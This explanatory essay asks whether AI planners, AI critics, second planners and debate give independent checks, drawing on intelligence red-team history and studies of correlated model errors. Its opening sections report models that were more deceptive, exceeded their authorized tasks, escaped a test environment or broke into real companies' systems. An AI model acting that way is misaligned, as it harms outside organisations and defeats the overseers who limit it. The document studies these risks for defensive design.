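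Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on that report.

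Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on its models not having severe hidden misalignment. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models are severely misaligned across all situations without anyone knowing, but only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Such misalignment would be especially serious if the planner, the subagents and the monitor all ran on the same model.

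In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. A planner that exceeds its authorization could pass that fault on to its subagents, since it also sets their limits. The decision shows that testing can catch a bad model before customers use it as a planner and that a company will sometimes accept the delay, but not how many subtler faults the same tests miss.

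### Has a planner caused a large incident?

Several serious incidents in 2026 involved agents, and some involved many of them. However, no published investigation appears to have traced a large incident to an AI planner's bad briefing.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. But a large group of agents doesn't necessarily have a planner. In another case, described in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and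 used it as a message board to work on tasks together, which sounds more like cooperation among equals.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards were off.

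Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the closest parallel to a bad briefing. In four cases, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The false statement came from how people had set up the tests, but an AI planner that gave it to 200 subagents could cause the same harm on a larger scale.

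People disagree about how far the false statement excuses the models. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, according to the criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. An agent that believes it is in a simulation can still notice signs that it isn't, just as a payments subagent can notice the rejected certificate.

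Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including subagents' logs, and found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring, but the search may have missed some. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that software had selected in a first scan, and an earlier search had missed the fourth incident. Investigators looking for break-ins might also overlook a planner's mistake, because the subagent that took the harmful action is much easier to find than the sentence in the planner's brief that led to it.

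### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together. The planner has to be badly wrong in a high-stakes setting and have enough access to act, and the people and safety equipment around it have to fail too. Power companies and armies had reasons to install independent checks long before they had AI. With a single planner, people also have one place to look for trouble and one agent to stop.

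Current models don't seem very good at hiding a plot either. Rein notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and logs. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risk to organizations came from agents that weren't capable enough, and much less from agents skilled at deceiving people. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. In several of the incidents, people had connected the agents to the internet and switched off their safeguards.

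These are good reasons to think that today's planners are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they are less convincing about the next few years. Some of them depend on planners having limited abilities and humans being closely involved, and AI companies are working hard to make models more capable and independent. Nobody can say precisely how fast the risk is changing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

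A mistaken or misled planner needs fewer new abilities to cause a disaster than a planner with its own aims. It only has to be wrong while people trust it with something important. It doesn't have to hide anything, coordinate a secret project or survive an attempt to shut it down, so this kind of accident is the more likely danger in the near term.

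## Do red cells and devil's advocates work among people?

One defence against mistakes people make confidently is to assign someone to look for them. Intelligence agencies have tried this for half a century, and psychologists have tested several versions on students and working analysts. Disagreement often helps people think, but it is hard to produce by assigning someone to disagree.

### Four procedures

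A devil's advocate is an assigned critic, a role Israeli intelligence adopted after 1973. The advocate sets out the main judgment and its evidence, picks the assumptions that look weakest, and builds the best case for another explanation. In the payments investigation, an advocate might challenge the assumption that the trouble began with the network change.

A red cell is a separate group that writes alternative assessments or reasons as an adversary would. It has more freedom than a devil's advocate, who starts from someone else's conclusion. A red cell might ask how an attacker would keep the company's engineers busy, then check the maintenance records for a false note.

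Competing teams receive the same question and evidence, work separately and then defend their answers. Neither team has to oppose the other, so they may agree.

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a written method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst:

1. lists all the plausible explanations
2. lists the relevant evidence
3. marks whether each item fits or conflicts with each explanation
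4. drops items that fit every explanation equally well
5. prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it
6. checks whether the answer would change if a key item were wrong
7. names future observations that would confirm or overturn the conclusion.

In step 5, the unusual one, Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on what each explanation can't account for, because a wrong explanation can still fit much of the evidence. Troop movements, for example, fit both an exercise and an invasion.

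Agencies class devil's advocacy, team competitions and ACH as structured analytic techniques, meaning set procedures that make analysts expose their assumptions and consider alternatives.

### A matrix for the payments failure

Suppose the network change was finished by 8 p.m. and payments began to fail at midnight. An engineer using ACH might compare three explanations:

| Evidence | Network change | Expired certificate | Outage at the card processor |
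|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments are failing | fits | fits | fits |
| The network changed that evening | fits | neutral | neutral |
| Payments worked until exactly midnight | conflicts | fits | neutral |
| Other systems on the network work normally | conflicts | fits | fits |
| Other machines rejected the server's certificate | conflicts | fits | conflicts |
| The briefing states that someone checked all certificates | neutral | conflicts | neutral |
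| **Conflicts** | **3** | **1** | **1** |

The evidence in the top row fits every explanation, so the engineer can drop it. The network change conflicts with the most evidence, but counting conflicts can't separate the other two explanations. The engineer then has to judge how reliable each conflicting item is. A machine recorded the rejected certificate, and anyone can look up the error, but nobody knows where the claim about checking the certificates came from. If that claim is unfounded, nothing in the table conflicts with the certificate explanation.

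Bayes' rule shows how much a single strong item can matter. Suppose the engineer starts out 70% sure of the network change, 20% of an outage and 10% of a certificate problem. A rejected certificate would appear in the logs 95% of the time if the certificate had expired, and 2% of the time otherwise. After the engineer sees the error, the probability that the certificate is to blame becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.02) = 0.84, or 84%.

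One line in one report can therefore overturn a theory that started out seven times as likely. But the method depends on which hypotheses are listed at the top of the table. An engineer who listed the nine parts of the network as nine hypotheses would choose a wrong one even after comparing them carefully.

### From Colby's proposal to the Red Cell

The October 1973 war surprised both American and Israeli intelligence. Two days before it began, the American agencies judged major hostilities unlikely in their joint watch report. William Colby, who had been director of central intelligence for about a month, concluded that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus.

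Colby's staff experimented almost at once, and in January 1974 one of them played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. A formal proposal took until November. Its writers interviewed the managers who would have to work with a permanent challenger, and most of those managers didn't want one.

Some managers thought the dissent would be artificial, because everyone would know the advocate was playing a role, and the role would push him or her toward extreme positions. Others said many papers had deadlines too tight for another round of argument. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, expected such an opinion to confuse policymakers. He added in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it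 would be rash to assume they always are.

Richard Shryock, whose division had studied the 1973 failure, thought the managers were worrying about the wrong audience. He thought a challenger should mainly help analysts notice what they had overlooked, and only secondarily give policymakers another view. The best person for this would not share the specialists' preconceptions or read all the daily reporting.

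According to the proposal, managers generally preferred the options least likely to change anything. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only if a paper was unusually important or plainly controversial, or if an error in it would do serious harm. No surviving record shows that Colby acted on the compromise.

The CIA created a permanent group only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, George Tenet ordered a "red cell" to think unconventionally, and it was running within days. Its job was to provoke thought, not to give the agency's official view. The Defense Intelligence Agency also added a devil's advocate.

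The CIA already had a Red Cell when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate on Iraq. Declassified Red Cell papers from March 2003, one of them numbered 107, considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile. But the Senate committee found no red-team challenge to the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A group can apparently write 100 provocative papers in 18 months without anyone asking it to question the most important assumption.

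### Team A and Team B

The best-known contest between teams took place in 1976. A board of outside advisers to the president wanted a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby had put the board off, but his successor as CIA director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. One pair of teams studied Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third Soviet objectives. In each pair, the A team was made up of the agencies' own analysts, while Bush and a committee of the board chose the B team.

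The B teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The B team on Soviet objectives, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the agencies' analysts, and someone leaked it.

People still disagree about whether Team B was useful. Its defenders say it exposed the agencies' mistaken assumption that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Critics point out that it suggested the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it raised the possibility that one was already in secret use.

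Both sides may be right, because a team can spot a bias in someone else's reasoning and replace it with the opposite bias. Pipes's team consisted of people known to take a darker view of Soviet intentions, so the direction of their disagreement was predictable. The WMD Commission later cited Team B as an example to avoid, and wanted contrarian groups that didn't just take a harder line.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

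In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of experiments on devil's advocacy. The experiments usually compared people who received only an expert's recommendation with people who also received a critique of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Nemeth's own account, *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), describes a first experiment in which groups of four discussed compensation for an injured person. The participants were separated by partitions and communicated by computer, without knowing that the researchers had prewritten the messages they read. Everyone favoured a payment below $150,000. In some groups, one member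 appeared to argue for much more, either sincerely or because the experimenter had assigned the role of devil's advocate.

Although the arguments were identical, participants who faced a sincere dissenter went on to consider both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in defence of their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a second experiment, which compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know what the first advocate believed. They knew that the second privately agreed with the majority and that the third believed the assigned case. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants proposed solutions. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate who believed the assigned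 case did no better than the other two. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position.

These experiments don't contradict Schwenk's result, because he mostly compared a devil's advocate with no challenge. The experiments also measured how widely people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, and sincere dissent could make a group more inventive but still leave it with the wrong answer.

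Assigning someone to object also makes the objection less informative. Suppose 5% of briefings are wrong and a devil's advocate objects to every briefing. The chance of an error after an objection is still 5%, unless the advocate finds evidence of a problem. Now suppose a colleague objects only when worried, which happens with half of the wrong briefings and 5% of the sound ones. In 10,000 jobs, the colleague objects to 250 wrong briefings and 475 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of an error to 34%.

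A devil's advocate seems to help more when a group already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate. Groups with both mixed opinions and an advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing option. Perhaps having an advocate gave members who already had doubts a reason to voice them.

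In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania with 148 people, groups with an assigned devil's advocate found more accurate solutions to a survival problem but felt less united. Dissent doesn't always have a social downside, since participants in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) were more satisfied when an AI system supplied the counterarguments.

Nemeth doesn't think a quick exercise can replace a real dissenter. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, the closest substitute she suggests is for people to spend several days writing a serious case against their own decision and then answer questions about it.

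### Trials of competing hypotheses

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial of ACH. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization either to use ACH after half a day of training or to work however they liked.

Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, from 5% to 45%, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

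| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made the analysts more careful in some ways but not noticeably more accurate. It has no step for considering population shares, which mattered in this task, and most analysts who learned it ignored them. Only five of the 25 followed its rule to count only the evidence against each tribe. Most weighed the evidence both for and against, which was probably sensible.

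The trial was too small to settle whether ACH helps, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Many of the untrained analysts also drew a similar matrix without being told to. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is a good argument about weighing evidence, but the researchers gave everyone the four possible answers. The trial therefore couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which is what the payments planner needed.

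Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities the same analysts had given. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that they strayed further from basic rules, such as that probabilities must add up to 100%. Correcting the probabilities mathematically and averaging them across analysts worked much better. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the analysts share.

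Other trials give ACH little support. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either ACH or general facts about bias, then let them ask questions about a criminal case. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and they gave similar estimates of how likely he or she was to be guilty. Only around a third of the students taught ACH used its matrix.

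Many analysts may also not have the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to correct. In research published in 2024, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets evaluated pairs of hypotheses. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each one, and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The tasks supplied all the evidence, though, so the results don't show how analysts choose what to look for.

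### Techniques in daily use

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, found that the agencies were promoting these techniques without routinely checking whether they worked. In a pilot study, the researchers read 63 finished intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found some use of a technique in 18 of them (29%).

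The reviewers judged that the papers using these techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. This is modest evidence, because the agencies' analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, the reviewers could see which papers used them, and nobody scored the conclusions for accuracy. The papers also used the techniques to explore how events might develop, and none used them to settle a factual question about the past or present, such as whether Iraq had weapons or why payments are failing.

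Stephen Coulthart was more favourable in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which is closely related to his 2017 review. He evaluated 12 techniques using a sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong support for devil's advocacy, brainstorming and ACH, though the later British trial weakens the case for ACH. He also found that weighing evidence mattered more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. In the payments matrix, too, the engineer learned more by asking how reliable the items were than by counting conflicts.

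A third of the 80 analysts in Coulthart's survey had never used the techniques. Analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them, although Artner and colleagues heard almost everywhere that the techniques took too long. Training and belief in the techniques' value were better predictors of use. Managers may be wrong to blame deadlines, or the survey may have been too small to detect their effect.

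### Are some failures inevitable?

In the 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reform could abolish intelligence failures. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe. Better procedures can improve analysis somewhat, but each has drawbacks. Preparing for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the other side. Leaders who hear many advocates can choose the one they like. People stop listening to a devil's advocate who objects routinely.

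False alarms are the hardest of these drawbacks to avoid. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 alarming military build-ups end in an attack, and that a red cell warns before eight of those attacks but also before 10% of the 990 harmless build-ups. Then 99 of its 107 warnings would be false. Mobilizing every time would still be worthwhile if being ready for an attack saved more than about 13 times the cost of a mobilization. But this calculation assumes that leaders take the 107th warning as seriously as the first, and Israel's experience in the spring of 1973 suggests they may not.

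One reply is that leaders can begin with a quick check, since not every warning calls for a mobilization. On the eve of the 1973 war, someone could have asked whether Israel's listening devices in Egypt were switched on. Leaders can tolerate many more false alarms from a challenger who proposes a five-minute test than from one who wants to call up the reserves.

Another reply is that even if some failures are inevitable, their number isn't fixed. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence funded from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that agencies combine forecasting methods with structured techniques. Betts might not object, since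 he also expected small improvements. Forecasters can measure such gains because they answer many questions with clear outcomes, but surprise attacks are rare, so gains in predicting them are harder to measure.

Case studies of famous disasters make analysts look worse than they are. When a devil's advocate prevents a mistake, there is usually no inquiry, and the public may never hear of it. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found them very good overall and, if anything, too cautious. Trusting the prevailing assessment was disastrous in 1973, but it probably leads to the right answer most of the time.

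Advocates of red teams can also pick cases that favor their view. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) argues for red teams throughout the US Army and, based on an interview with a retired general, credits red-team analysis with helping the 1989 invasion of Panama. Without comparable operations that had no red team, it's hard to know how much difference the analysis made.

### What makes a challenge effective

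No experiment has tested which features of a red cell matter most. The best clues come from cases and from people who have served on red cells.

Access to the raw evidence matters a lot. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the Energy Department had that access, whereas the CIA's contractors saw only what the CIA gave them. In the payments investigation, a red cell that read only the planner's briefing might notice that the briefing sounded overconfident, but it would need the server's logs to find the rejected certificate.

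Challengers also need independence, both from the people they criticize and from the belief in question. The Israeli unit's direct line to the head of Aman protects its papers but doesn't ensure that its members think differently. Team B had plenty of independence from the CIA, but its members had strong views of their own. Shryock's idea of a capable outsider who hasn't absorbed the specialists' assumptions partly avoids both problems.

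Several of the managers who opposed Colby's plan made the good point that a challenge helps most early, while analysts are still forming a view. An engineer who questions the network theory before the planner writes its briefings has only one sentence to change, but an hour later nine reports may seem to support the theory.

Finally, someone has to be obliged to answer the red team's challenges. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes serving on the red team at US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government collapsed in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

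According to Gerber, the planners accepted that the team might be right, but nothing required them to show the alternatives to the commander, and they had no clear process for turning those alternatives into plans. This is a former member's account and may leave out warnings that proved wrong, but it suggests that persuading the planners wasn't enough. The Army closed its red-team school in 2021, and many commands have since kept groups that imitate the enemy but dropped those that question their own side's reasoning.

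Gerber would require planners to explain in writing why they set a red team's findings aside. American intelligence analysts have had a similar duty since 2015, when a revised directive required them to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected them. Such a rule could easily become a formality, a danger that Artner and colleagues see in structured techniques generally. Requiring answers that others can check would help. For example, a planner could dismiss a question about the certificate with "considered and rejected", but not if its reply had to include the expiry date.

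## Do AI critics and second planners add independent judgement?

An AI critic avoids some of the problems of a human red team. It can review a plan in minutes, at a small fraction of the cost of a team of analysts, and it has no career to protect. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), AI agents may be a good alternative to human devil's advocates, who risk being disliked and can struggle to argue for positions they don't hold. An engineer can also restart an AI critic with no memory of the discussion. Similarly, in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervisor agent created a "Fresh-Eyes Agent" on its own to retry approaches the team had already dismissed.

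However, the critic may run on the same model as the planner. An agent's role is usually a few lines of text, and changing them doesn't change the underlying model. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a case study of a planner and eight specialists on one platform, cautions that separate roles don't by themselves make agents' judgments independent.

### Copies make similar choices

Copies of a model can behave very alike. In an early version of Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects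 ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

A shared theory about why payments are failing could do a lot of harm, unlike a shared branch name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. A critic might therefore be more independent if it read different material or used a different model.

Copies of a model are also bad at catching each other's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well models check answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the researchers hid where each answer came from.

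Using a different model doesn't fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

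### How alike are models from different companies?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

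The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. For someone choosing a second planner, the chance that it will fail when the first one does matters more. *FinGREAT* (2026) provides the figures to calculate this for two of the best recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were equally accurate at classifying 483 financial passages. Together they misclassified 43 passages, 27 of which both got wrong, so each model made 35 errors and shared 77% of them with the other. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only two or three in common.

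Some of this overlap may come from flawed test questions rather than shared flaws in the models. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still miss may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both missed 15 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them. But the study also found a question where every model answered "D" and the answer key listed "B", and the models may have been right.

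Forecasts don't depend on an answer key in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from a separate 2014 study.

Models sometimes make different mistakes. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations of Buddhist texts by four models and found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of them, only one model made such an error. However, the researchers judged fewer than half of the translations of those passages, choosing the ones that looked most unusual, so they may have missed errors that several models shared. An engineer would have to test two models on the kind of work they will do to know whether their mistakes are independent.

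### What happened when engineers tried this with software

Engineers studied a similar problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The calculations behind the method assumed that separate programmers would make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students couldn't discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it.

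In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. Programs from both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same error.

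In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

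Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three. This was largely because two sound programs could outvote a bad one, including one that failed 10,469 times. But nearly a third of the possible groups of three still failed, about 416 times each on average. In most of those groups, two of the three programs probably had the same fault, so the vote didn't correct it.

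All the programs in each experiment also came from one specification. If that specification had described the wrong task, programmers who made no mistakes would still have produced programs that agreed on the wrong output. Similarly, nine careful subagents would all search the network for a fault that isn't there if the planner told them to.

### Adding a second planner

Suppose the company adds a second planner to its payments team. Both planners read the engineer's request and write a briefing without seeing each other's work, and each is wrong in 5% of jobs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

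0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of jobs.

But if the second planner is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first one is, both are wrong in

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3% of jobs.

When only one planner is wrong, the two briefings disagree, and the company can ask a person to review them. This happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of jobs if errors are independent, and in 2 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4% if they are correlated. The table shows the results for 10,000 jobs at $50 per review, assuming for now that when both planners are wrong, they make the same mistake.

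| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners wrong | 25 | 300 |
| Planners disagree | 950 | 400 |
| Cost of reviewing disagreements | $47,500 | $20,000 |
| First planner's bad briefings caught | 475 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Chance of an error when they agree | 0.3% | 3.1% |

In both cases, half of the disagreements are the second planner's mistakes, so catching one of the first planner's bad briefings takes two reviews on average, or $100. Running the second planner at $1 a job adds about $21 per bad briefing caught if the errors are independent, and $50 if they are correlated. The correlated pair is therefore still fairly good value for each mistake it catches, but it leaves 300 bad briefings that nobody has a reason to review.

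A low rate of disagreement can make a pair of planners look better than it is. Two independent planners that were each wrong only 2% of the time would disagree in 3.9% of jobs, almost the same rate as the correlated pair. But they would both be wrong in about four jobs out of 10,000, compared with 300 for the correlated pair. To tell these pairs apart, someone has to check a sample of the jobs on which the planners agreed.

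Fewer than 300 errors might go unnoticed, since two wrong planners may pick different wrong causes. If they picked the same one two thirds of the time, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku did in that small sample, 200 bad briefings would go unnoticed and the other 100 would show up as disagreements.

Is 60% realistic? *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges that checked product labels for online shops. It was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. If two planners each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

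e + ρ(1 − e).

With e = 0.05, this gives 55% for planners from the same family and 37% for planners from different families. Both planners would be wrong in 2.8% of jobs if they came from the same family and 1.9% if they came from different ones. By this estimate, choosing a second planner from another family would cut joint failures by about a third. This is only a rough guide, because checking a product label is much simpler than planning an investigation.

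### Should both planners have to approve?

If a company doesn't have time to send every disagreement to a person, it needs a rule for what happens when only one planner approves an action. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares two such rules. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, while in a polyarchy it goes ahead if either one does.

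If each reviewer independently approves a particular project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, because the second reviewer can still approve a project that the first rejects. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than the hierarchy.

Suppose two planners review 10,000 proposed repairs to the payment system, of which 9,500 are sound. Each planner approves 90% of the sound repairs and 20% of the bad ones, independently of the other.

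| Rule | Sound repairs blocked | Bad repairs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One planner decides | 950 | 100 |
| Both must approve | 1,805 | 20 |
| Either may approve | 95 | 180 |

Requiring both planners to approve a repair, rather than either one, stops 160 more bad repairs but blocks 1,710 more sound ones. Requiring both is worthwhile if a bad repair does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Restarting the payment server during trading hours could easily meet that test. Checking a certificate's expiry date has almost no downside, so either planner's approval is enough.

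The two rules produce different results only if the planners sometimes decide differently. If they always made the same decision, both rules would produce the results in the top row of the table, and the company would be paying for a second planner that changed nothing. Sah and Stiglitz also weighed the benefits of further reviews against their cost in a later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988).

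### Does debate help, or do extra attempts?

In an AI debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Debate often beats one agent that answers once, but five agents debating for three rounds call a model 15 times. A fair test would also give the single agent more attempts, for example by taking the most common of many answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this test to the results of nine published studies. Debate or another form of teamwork had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent also had several attempts. Many of those 53 wins had been small enough to be due to chance. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so these numbers don't show how often teamwork helps in general.

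In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time. A vote on five agents' first answers, before they had read anything from each other, was right 74.7% of the time. After the five agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time. The extra attempts therefore added nearly eight points and the discussion lost about three of them, although debate would seem to add 4.5 points if it were compared only with the single agent.

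Discussion can lower accuracy because agents give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If a share p of the agents is right, the expected change in that share is

(1 − p) × 0.20 − p × 0.10.

The share of agents that are right, p, rises only if it is below two thirds. A group that starts 80% right will fall to 76% after one round and keep drifting toward 67%. The model leaves out that real agents are more likely to switch when many others disagree with them, but it shows why debate can help a weak group and hurt a strong one.

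Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, on 250 difficult exam questions. The debaters scored 56.7%, while a vote on 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with about 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. More worryingly, the debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. When the debaters read messages about unrelated questions instead of each other's arguments, they still scored 55.0%, so the arguments seem to have made little difference.

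Debate can help more when agents hold different evidence. In a hidden-profile test, where each agent saw only some of the facts, debating agents were right 18.2% of the time. A vote among agents that didn't communicate, with nearly the same token budget, was right 1.0% of the time. More attempts can't make up for facts an agent never sees. But both results were worse than random guessing (25%), and a single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time.

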